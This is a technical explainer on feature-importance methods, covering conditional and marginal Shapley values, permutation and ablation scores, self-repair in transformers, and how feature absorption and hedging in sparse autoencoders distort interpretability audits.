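$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{-S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

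Take a model that computes $f = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where both are standardised normal variables with correlation $r$. In the conditional version, if $x_1$ comes first it gets all the credit. If $x_2$ comes first it gets $rx_2$, because it helps predict $x_1$, and $x_1$ gets the remaining $x_1 - rx_2$. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}rx_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}rx_2.$$

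The table compares the overall scores when $r = 0.9$ and the true outcome is $x_1$ plus noise. Each Shapley score is the average of the squared Shapley values over examples, following Zhu and Apley.

| Score | $x_1$ (used) | $x_2$ (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 0 |
| Drop and refit | 0.19 | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.39 | 0.20 |

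"Conditional" means something different for permutation importance than for Shapley values. Conditional permutation lowers a variable's score when its information is also available from other variables. Conditional Shapley values can assign some of the credit to variables the model doesn't use, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's toy example.

*shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, criticizes marginal values because they require extrapolation when features are strongly dependent. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, concludes that conditional values are causally unsound and recommends marginal ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on whether the analyst wants to explain a model or learn about the world.

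To compare marginal and conditional Shapley values as explanations of a model, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by each version, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result mostly follows from the algebra, because a feature's marginal Shapley value in a linear model is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the drop in output from setting that feature to its average $\mu_i$.

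In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, conditional Shapley values were better than marginal ones at identifying the genes that affected a drug response. The simulation used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and made the response depend on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso, which tends to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave some credit to genes that the model had left out. Marginal values can also share credit among correlated genes if the model itself uses them, as Chen and colleagues showed with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated variables.

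Credit for an unused variable can be useful in an audit. In health records for 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths with a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't in the model, so its marginal score was zero, but its conditional score was nonzero because it is correlated with the variables in the model. A similar score for a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, could reveal that a model depends on proxies for it. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could also find them. Neither method would show that changing the characteristic alone affects the model's output.

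### Newer alternatives

Shuffling within a forest's cells works well on small data sets but becomes impractical on large ones. Foote and Krizanc therefore propose using TRIP, their test for extrapolation, to decide whether the extra computation is worthwhile. In simulations with 500 examples, two variables with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the median p-value for each independent variable was above 0.5. Variables with a correlation of only 0.25 mostly had p-values between 0.3 and 0.8, and their importance scores were only slightly inflated. The test loses power when data has many variables, so they suggest first combining the variables into a smaller number of summary variables.

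A conditional score can't undo bias that entered the model during training. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated an outcome equal to $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, along with three irrelevant variables. The correlation between the two signals, $x_1$ and $x_2$, was 0.5, and every other pair had a correlation of 0.8. An irrelevant variable's covariance with the outcome is therefore $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$, while a signal's is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. A tree that considers one variable at a time tends to prefer the irrelevant variables, which received the highest impurity importance on average over 1,000 simulations.

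Fröhlich and colleagues correct this by weighting the examples during training. Before a tree compares possible splits on a variable, the method gives more weight to unusual combinations of values, so that the variable is no longer correlated with the others in the weighted data. In neural networks, it reweights each small batch of training examples similarly. If a few rare examples get most of the weight, however, the model learns from less data. Users can limit this by setting a minimum effective sample size, but higher minimums favour accurate predictions over accurate importance scores. The method consistently improved importance scores in simulations of forests and neural networks, but it can't help an auditor whose model is already trained.

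Borgonovo and colleagues use the trained model and restrict the shuffling. They convert each variable to a normal distribution by rank, predict it from the other variables, shuffle the prediction errors across examples, add them back to the predictions and convert the results to the original scale. The new examples have the same distribution as the real data if the variables are jointly normal after the conversion by rank, a form of dependence called a *Gaussian copula*. In the ten-variable experiment, the scores nearly matched the correct conditional values for the linear model and the neural network, but varied more for the random forest.

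Zhu and Apley instead try to estimate the ordinary target, $b^2$ for a linear model, without extrapolating. They divide the range of $x_j$ into short intervals. For each example in an interval, they measure how much the output changes when $x_j$ moves from one end to the other with everything else fixed. They average these changes within each interval and add up the averages to get a curve of the variable's effect. The variance of this curve is the basic score. Other versions follow several curves to capture interactions. The method doesn't require retraining or a model of the variables.

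Zhu and Apley tested the new method on 100 neural networks, each trained on 200 examples with two strongly correlated variables of almost equal importance. Both variables should have scored about 0.3. Marginal Shapley values gave 0.689 and 0.005 on their worst network, while the new method gave 0.202 and 0.379 on its worst. In a test with 10,000 examples, $x_1$ and $x_2$ should have tied for first, but marginal Shapley values for a random forest ranked $x_3$ first because of its 0.9 correlation with $x_2$. The new method ranked $x_3$ third, with a score of 1.24 against 1.69 and 1.65 for the other two.

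However, a score can be correct by Zhu and Apley's standard and still have a large error by the conditional target. For example, Borgonovo and colleagues tried a different score, built from the same kind of small changes, on the ten-variable experiment. It rated all five variables with a coefficient of 1 equally, although two of them were strongly correlated.

### What the extra model has to get right

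Conditional methods all require "at least one more model", as Hooker and colleagues put it in the subtitle of their 2021 paper. LOCO needs a new model of the outcome for every variable. Conditional permutation, conditional Shapley values and knockoffs need a model of how the features depend on each other, and errors in that model bias the score.

The direction of the bias depends on the error in the feature model. Suppose the other variables explain 81% of the variance of $x_1$, but the analyst's model of the features captures only 50%. In the linear case, the conditional score is $b_1^2$ instead of $0.38b_1^2$, because the replacement values vary too much. A feature model that overfits instead shrinks the score towards zero, because it predicts each value almost exactly and leaves very little to shuffle.

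Two reasonable feature models can produce very different importance scores. On the Boston house price data, Borgonovo and colleagues' restricted shuffling reduced the importance of land zoning to 0.72, while a knockoff version with the same theoretical guarantee left it at 54.

Restricted shuffling can fail completely for some kinds of dependence. Foote and Krizanc simulated two variables as the coordinates of random points on a circle. The variables are uncorrelated, but each determines the other's absolute value. The best prediction of one from the other is always zero because positive and negative values are equally likely. Restricted shuffling would therefore shuffle the full values, as ordinary shuffling does, and create points far from the circle. TRIP still detected the problem because it measures distances rather than correlations.

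Better software can't remove the difficulty entirely. Watson and Wright cite proofs that no test of conditional independence is valid for every distribution and that no efficient method can generate knockoffs for every distribution. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) presents a method that works with any trained model and, for continuous variables, needs only the expected value of each variable given the others. It also doesn't require setting data aside for testing, so real effects are easier to detect.

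Conditional replacements stay within the range of realistic data, so they leave some behaviour untested even with a perfect model of the features. For example, they would not reveal that $5x_1 - 4x_2$ makes large errors when one thermometer fails.

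## Why can ablation overstate one component of a network and miss another?

Ablation applies the idea behind permutation importance to a network's internal components. It can overstate a component's importance when the replacement value puts the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, much as shuffling creates combinations of inputs that never occur. It can understate a component's importance when other components do the same job or compensate for the loss.

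### What to put in the component's place

A component has no "off" value, so the researcher has to choose a replacement. Suppose a component's activation has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the output changes by $w$ for each unit of activation. The average squared change in the output is then

$$\text{zero: } w^2(\mu^2+\sigma^2), \qquad \text{mean: } w^2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{another input's value: } 2w^2\sigma^2.$$

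The last expression is the formula for permutation importance in a linear model. With $\mu = 10$, $\sigma = 2$ and $w = 1$, the three scores are 104, 4 and 8. Almost all of the 104 comes from the constant part of the activation, which is the same for every input and so carries no information about the input. That part belongs in the score if a researcher wants to delete the component permanently, but it biases the score if the researcher wants to know how much the component helps the network tell inputs apart.

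Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the four main options.

| Ablation | Replacement value | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero is neutral for this component | The activation may never be near zero |
| Mean | The average over a set of inputs | Later layers can handle the average | If the activation is always −1 or +1, the average of 0 never occurs |
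| Resample | The component's value on another input | A realistic value is realistic in any context | The value may not fit the other activations, and it brings in information from the other input |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the model the lowest loss | The least harmful constant shows the cost of losing the information | The researcher has to search for the constant, which may itself be unrealistic |

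Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss on a chosen dataset, so replacing it with zero or the overall mean can't give a lower loss on that data. The gap between zero ablation and optimal ablation therefore estimates how much of a zero-ablation score comes from the replacement value.

Researchers disagree about mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists objections from earlier work: substituting the average can take the model out of distribution, affect performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model needs. The paper still uses mean ablation, arguing that the loss of accuracy in the explanation is "not so bad" and that activation patching finds much less complete circuits (sets of components that together produce a behaviour).

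To test a circuit, researchers often ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the resulting score, *faithfulness*, as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the average measure of the behaviour, $C$ is the circuit alone, $M$ is the whole model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. A second score, *completeness*, measures what remains when the researcher ablates the circuit itself, and should be 0.

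How well a circuit appears to work can depend on which values replace the rest of the network. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), one circuit preserved 33% of the model's predictions when zeros replaced everything else, but only 3% when resampled values did. Zero ablation overstated this circuit's performance partly because many components outside it normally lower the predicted token's score. Setting them to zero removes that effect, and can even raise the score above its level in the intact model.

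Li and Subramani found that the choice between zero and mean ablation mattered much less when they ablated the circuits and left the rest of the network running. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between attention layers), and at 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits of single neurons, depending on how they selected the neurons. Switching methods didn't change their main conclusions, but it did change some individual results. In one Llama model, the extra damage from ablating neuron circuits rather than random neurons fell from 0.49 to 0.36 of the original accuracy. One likely reason for the contrast with *Through the Looking Glass* is that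 Li and Subramani replaced a small part of each network, while testing a circuit on its own replaces nearly all of it.

The same experiments showed that ablation can overstate a component's importance to a particular task, whichever replacement is used. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, and by 1.6 points more under mean ablation. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which the models needed for every task. An auditor who ablated one of these blocks and saw deception stop could easily credit the block with a special role in deception. Circuits of individual neurons were more task-specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but few of their neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

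### Missingness bias

Removing input features causes a related problem. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained an image model to detect brain tumours. It correctly classified one scan as "tumour", but classified it as "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image and left the tumour visible. This is an example of *missingness bias*, a systematic distortion caused by the model's response to unnatural inputs. An importance score would wrongly treat the blacked-out regions as evidence of a tumour.

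Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after ablation. If $p_k$ is the share of clean inputs assigned to class $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of ablated inputs, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

If the model predicts "tumour" for half of the clean scans and a tenth of the ablated ones, the bias is $0.1\ln 0.2 + 0.9\ln 1.8 \approx 0.37$. The measure misses errors that cancel out, and it counts some shifts that are unavoidable. A model given a completely black image has to give the same answer every time, so the share of predictions in each class will shift even if the model handles missing information sensibly.

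Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its output scores $z$:

$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the adjusted prediction for an ablated input matches the model's original prediction for the clean input. The fitting problem is convex, so standard training methods can find the best correction of this form. They fit a separate correction for each fraction of features removed, because the bias depends on that fraction.

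Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical data sets of images, text and tables. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on ablated inputs did, although retraining worked better on the brain scans. On those scans, MCal also improved the rankings from SHAP and from LIME, another method that masks features. For two of the tables, using the model's built-in support for missing values made the bias worse.

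The correction uses only the class scores, so it can remove a general tilt towards "healthy" but can't restore the evidence that a particular mask removed. Its target is the clean prediction even when the mask covers the tumour, so it may also shrink some drops that correctly reflect lost evidence. Sridhar and colleagues tested the correction on input features, not internal components. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrix $W$ would need ten billion entries, so they suggest using a diagonal matrix, which needs far fewer.

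A replacement value can also hide an important feature. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examines pressure recordings from the oesophagus, in which the absence of normal pressure can be a sign of disease. Integrated gradients scales each feature's score by its distance from the baseline, so a region with no pressure scores zero against a baseline of zero, even if the model based its diagnosis on that region. Geiger and colleagues instead generate a healthy version of each recording and use it as the baseline. On three medical data sets, this gave more accurate attributions than zero, blurred or random baselines.

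### When either of two components is enough

Suppose a network's output is $\max(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two components. Both equal 1 in a normal run, and ablating a component sets its activation to 0. Ablating either component alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is still active. Each therefore gets a score of zero, although ablating both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

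In the reverse test, called *restoration*, a researcher starts from a run in which both components are 0 and uses activation patching to copy in one component's normal value. The table compares the changes in output and adds the function $\min(a, b)$, which needs both components.

| Output and normal values | Ablate $a$ | Ablate $b$ | Ablate both | Restore $a$ | Restore $b$ | Shapley values of $a$ and $b$ |
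|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$, with $a=1$, $b=1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $\max(a,b)$, with $a=1$, $b=0.8$ | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| $\min(a,b)$, with $a=1$, $b=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Ablating a component tests whether it is *necessary* for the behaviour, and restoring it tests whether it is *sufficient*. In the first row, each component is sufficient but neither is necessary, so an auditor who ablated them one at a time would miss both. An auditor who restored components one at a time would miss both in the last row, where each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

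Shapley values give both components some credit in every row. In the first row, the component added first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. The values are the same in the last row, but a developer who wants to remove the behaviour would have to disable both components for $\max(a, b)$ and only one for $\min(a, b)$. Shapley values also shrink as the number of substitutes grows. If 20 components can each produce the output alone, each gets 0.05.

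Restoration can overstate how much the model uses a component. In the second row, restoring $b$ changes the output by 0.8, but $b$ makes no difference in a normal run because $a$ is larger. Ablating components in pairs would reveal the redundancy, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. Pairwise ablation would also miss any behaviour that each of three components can produce alone.

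Tests of necessity and sufficiency can also give different results when a model simply adds its components' outputs. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives a construction whose smallest case is a model that adds two components and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. On input A, each component outputs 1, so the sum is 2 and the answer is "yes". On input B, each outputs −0.5, so the sum is −1 and the answer is "no". Copying one component's value from A into the run on B raises the sum to 0.5 and changes the answer to "yes". Setting that component to zero on B instead raises the sum only to −0.5, so the answer stays "no".

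In this additive model, patching measures the difference between a component's values on the two inputs, while zero ablation measures its level on one of them, so neither score bounds the other. For example, a component that outputs 10 on both inputs gets a patching score of zero and a large ablation score. Khemais also trained small transformers on synthetic tasks and found a site where a single patch pushed the output past its value on the donor input, although ablating the site left most answers correct. A patching score well above an ablation score therefore doesn't prove that other components reacted to the ablation.

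### Do networks repair themselves?

Researchers have seen later components change their output after an ablation, an effect called *self-repair*. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified "name mover" heads that copy "Mary" to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads, which they called "backup name movers", contributed more to the correct answer.

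Later the same year, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model made later layers compensate, which they called the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of self-repair to the final normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size and so enlarges the remaining contributions when one is removed. They traced another part to a few neurons that normally lower the model's score for the answer and lower it less after the ablation. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

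*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measured how much the backups mask the effect of ablation in GPT-2 small. The model's logit, or raw score for a possible next token, is normally 2.57 higher for the correct name than for the wrong one. Ablating the three main name movers changed this margin by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight backups caused 1.9 times the total damage of ablating each one separately.

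Gong and colleagues also proved that scores measured only on the intact model can fail to identify a backup. The second row of the table above shows why. In a normal run, $b$ has an activation of 0.8, a gradient of zero and an ablation score of zero. An unrelated component with the same activation and no connection to the output would have the same three numbers, so no score calculated from them could distinguish the two. But after $a$ is ablated, ablating $b$ changes the output by 0.8, while ablating the unrelated component changes nothing.

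Gong and colleagues rank components by how much their ablation effect grows after the main components are removed. This method separated GPT-2's documented backup heads from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed from the intact model. But the researcher must already know which components to remove first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40.

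### Every ablation as a dose

"Backup" suggests that a component switches on when another fails. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating components were already working against the ablated one, and that ablation only removes the signal they were opposing. A single ablation can't distinguish the two explanations because it gives only one measurement, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps.

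Four models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) were asked whether simple factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, called the *core*, accounted for 53% to 57% of the gap between the scores for "true" and "false".

Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With $m$ as their midpoint and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, any replacement value $v$ corresponds to a *dose*

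$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of $+1$ leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and $-1$ gives it the value from the partner statement.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Replacing it with the midpoint, 4, gives a dose of 0 on both. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of $-2$ on the true statement, because zero is twice as far from the midpoint as the false partner's own value. On the false statement, zero gives a dose of $+2$, which strengthens the evidence for the correct answer. Zero ablation would therefore do three times as much damage as midpoint replacement on true statements if the effect were linear, and would make the model more confident on false ones.

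The other common methods also give uncontrolled doses. Mean ablation gives an average dose of about 0 when the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements. Individual doses can still be large when the two activations are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from the same balanced set leaves the neuron almost unchanged (a dose near $+1$) if the donor statement has the same truth value, and almost fully reverses it (a dose near $-1$) if it doesn't.

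Ahmad and colleagues then measured the contribution $E$ of neurons and other directions in later layers while holding the core at each dose. To do this, they replaced the later component's value with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin for the correct answer fell. A positive $E$ means that the component supports the correct answer, and a negative $E$ means that it opposes it. They propose the law

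$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The first term is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the gain $\gamma$ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. The paper calls a component with negative gain a *counterweight* and one with positive gain a *relay*.

One counterweight in Gemma had a fitted own term of −0.195 and a gain of −0.653. Its contribution was therefore about −0.85 in normal operation, −0.20 with the core at the midpoint, and +0.46 with the core reversed. The fitted line shows that this neuron pushed against the correct answer from the beginning and that its push weakened in proportion to the signal. A researcher who ablated the core and looked only at the change would see the neuron start to help.

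Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero at a false discovery rate of 5%. Fifty-two of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had gains close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. Ahmad and colleagues chose the candidates because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be different elsewhere in the network. Components whose weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The weights therefore help predict which components will seem to compensate, but not whether they are counterweights or relays.

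To test the law, they fitted each line at doses of $+1$, 0 and $-1$ and predicted the contributions at $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. The lines explained 65% of the variance in Mistral and up to 91% in Llama, and the median error was 9% of each component's range.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on name completion in GPT-2 small, using two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and Wang and colleagues had labelled five of them as backups. The largest gain was −0.89, for a head that other researchers had already found to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. The next largest was −0.13. Two of the three exceptions barely responded to the core. The third had a curved response, which became almost straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled the suppressing head along with the core.

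The evidence for a smooth response is stronger than the evidence for an exactly straight line. The count of 68 comes from testing whether each gain differs from zero, which does not test whether the response is linear. The held-out doses lie between fitted ones, and joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted the responses at those doses with about a quarter of the single line's squared error. A curve through the same three fitted points had even lower error. Beyond a dose of $-1$, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions still followed their fitted lines.

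The study covers ten heads in one small model, on one kind of true-or-false question read at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components elsewhere may really switch on only after an ablation. For example, in $\max(a, b)$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.8$, $b$ contributes nothing until $a$ falls below 0.8.

### Reading an ablation score

Suppose one component adds 1 to the output directly and a second component subtracts 0.4 in response, so the normal output is 0.6. Ablating the first component removes both effects, so the output falls to zero and the ablation score is 0.6. This score is correct as a measure of the first component's total effect on the output, which includes the subtraction it causes. It is an underestimate only as a measure of the component's direct contribution. Someone who expected a drop of 1 would say that the network had repaired 0.4 of the damage, even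 though the second component was already subtracting that 0.4 before the ablation.

If $b$ is a true backup for $a$, as in $\max(a, b)$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.8$, ablating $a$ lowers the output by only 0.2, although $a$ alone sets the output in normal operation. A low score can therefore mean that a component has a small total effect or that another component can replace it. Partial ablation can help an auditor distinguish these cases. Reducing the signal by 10% lowers the output by 0.06 in the counterweight example, a tenth of the full ablation score. In the backup example, it lowers the output by 0.1, half of the full score, because $b$ has not yet taken effect.

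Standing opposition explains only part of the compensation in some models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL on the same name-completion task, and compensation restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression by heads that normally oppose the answer accounted for 0.32 of this, the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks for 0.51, and the final normalisation for most of the rest. The 0.51 doesn't by itself contradict Ahmad and colleagues, since those other components could include more counterweights. Researchers would have to measure each component at several doses to find out.

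Compensation also varied with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing the same direct contribution of 0.5 logits. In the smallest, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, so the correct name's lead grew slightly. In the largest, with 12 billion, that lead fell by 0.38 logits. The suppressing heads were much weaker in the largest model, so there was less suppression to lift. Heads with equal direct contributions could therefore look irrelevant in the smallest model and important in the largest.

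## How does correlation distort the latents before any importance is computed?

Correlation in the training data changes what an SAE's latents represent, so an importance score can be accurate for a latent but wrong for the concept in its label. In an ordinary data table, a column headed "age" contains ages whatever it is correlated with, and correlation can only affect how a model uses it. An SAE has to learn its features, and training searches for a dictionary that reconstructs the activations with few latents active at once. If two concepts often occur together, the best dictionary by that standard may not have a separate latent for each. A conditional importance score can't correct this, because the features it conditions on are already the wrong ones. The nearest equivalent in ordinary statistics is merging correlated columns into summary variables and then scoring the summaries.

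### Absorption: when a general latent goes silent

The word "short" always starts with S. An SAE with one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short" would need both to be active on that word. If it adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent, it can leave the general latent inactive on "short" and use only one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and proved that it lowers the training loss.

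Let $f_1$ be the direction of the general concept and $f_2$ that of the specific one, perpendicular and of length 1. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot h\big), \quad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(f_2 \cdot h), \qquad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

When only the general concept is present, the activities are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. When both are present, the activities are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is again exact:

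$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

If the general concept occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and with the specific one with probability $p_{11}$, the average total activity is $p_{10} + (2-\delta)p_{11}$. Absorption therefore reduces the sparsity penalty without adding any error. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, the general concept is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, so full absorption ($\delta = 1$) lowers the total from 0.30 to 0.25. In the many SAEs that fix the length of every $d_j$ at 1, the total still falls, but only to 0.27. An SAE trained on artificial activations with these frequencies learned a general latent that was inactive whenever the specific concept was present.

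Suppose a model's output equals the amount of $f_1$ in its activations, so the general concept contributes 1 on every input that contains it. Under full absorption, ablating the general latent lowers the output by 1 when the general concept occurs alone and by 0 when the specific concept is also present. In the second case, the specific latent is credited with the effect. The general latent's average score falls only from 0.25 to 0.20, which might not change its rank, but its score is completely wrong on inputs that contain the specific concept. If a latent for deception did not activate on faked test results, for example, an auditor who relied on it would miss those cases.

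Chanin and colleagues found a real example in a Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 16,000 latents. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its direction aligned with "starts with S" only about a fifth as well as the first latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that concept. When the model had to name the word's first letter, ablating the second latent had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared after the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. The model was using the general concept, but the ablation score attributed the effect to a latent that anyone would label "short".

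Absorption can occur even when the specific concept doesn't always imply the general one. In another toy model, the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent's activity still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present. Chanin and colleagues' measure of absorption in real models misses such partial cases, because it counts only words on which the general latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains absorption geometrically. Concepts in a hierarchy are unstable in an optimal sparse dictionary unless their directions are perfectly aligned, and absorption replaces them with stable, mutually exclusive concepts, such as "short" and "starts with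 S but isn't short".

### Hedging: when one latent covers two concepts

Absorption requires a latent for each concept. If the dictionary is too small, a latent that mainly represents one concept can take on part of a correlated concept. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this with a one-latent SAE and activations containing two concepts. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs, and the researchers varied how often the second occurred.

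| Frequency of second concept when first is present | Frequency when first is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | The first concept only |
| 20% | 0% | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| 20% | 10% | A mixture with a weak sparsity penalty, the first only with a strong one |
| 10% | 20% | The first, minus some of the second |

A short calculation explains the "quarter". Suppose the latent uses one direction of length 1, $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$, for both encoding and decoding, and the second concept occurs only with the first, with probability $q$. The squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ when the first concept is alone and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both are present. The average is lowest when

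$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{1-q}.$$

For $q = 0.2$ this gives $\tan\theta = 0.24$, close to the ratio in the experiment. Mixing lowers the average error on inputs with the first concept from 0.20 to 0.15. The reconstruction term therefore causes hedging, whereas the sparsity term causes absorption. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because mixing in the second concept never makes the latent active on more inputs.

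Suppose that a behaviour depends only on the amount of $f_2$. Ablating the mixed latent when both concepts are present removes 0.28 of $f_2$, so the latent gets a score of 0.28. An auditor who labelled the latent by its main component, the first concept, would report the wrong cause. Ablation also has an effect when the second concept is absent, because it leaves the activation with $-0.22$ of $f_2$.

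To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They also continued training the original SAE on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, its direction should lose that part. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between old latent $i$'s direction in the extended SAE and in the original one, after both have finished training. The *hedging degree* is

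$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\Delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\Delta_i\|\Big),$$

where $L$ is the number of old latents, $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps only the part of the change that lies along the 64 new directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ does the same for 64 random directions. A value above zero means that the old latents changed along the new directions more than chance would predict.

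They applied the measure to Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, and no width eliminated it. The measure can be used to compare SAEs, but it doesn't give the share of latents that are mixed, and its value depends on how many latents the researcher adds. Random directions may also be too easy a comparison, because both new latents and ordinary training drift probably follow the directions in which activations vary most. That would raise the score without any hedging.

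In one case, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had apparently represented a mix of "rel" and style sheets.

### Why no dictionary size solves both

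Widening a dictionary gives more concepts their own latents, which reduces hedging. But once a specific concept has its own latent, that latent can absorb the general one. *A is for Absorption* reports that absorption became more common as dictionaries grew wider and sparser.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship between concepts | One implies the other, at least usually | Any correlation, positive or negative |
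| Latents available | One for each concept | Too few |
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |
| Error in importance | Too low for the general latent where the specific concept is present | Credit for a concept missing from the label |

Wide dictionaries also split concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. If the model responds to punctuation in general, these latents share the importance of punctuation, and none may rank high enough for an auditor to notice.

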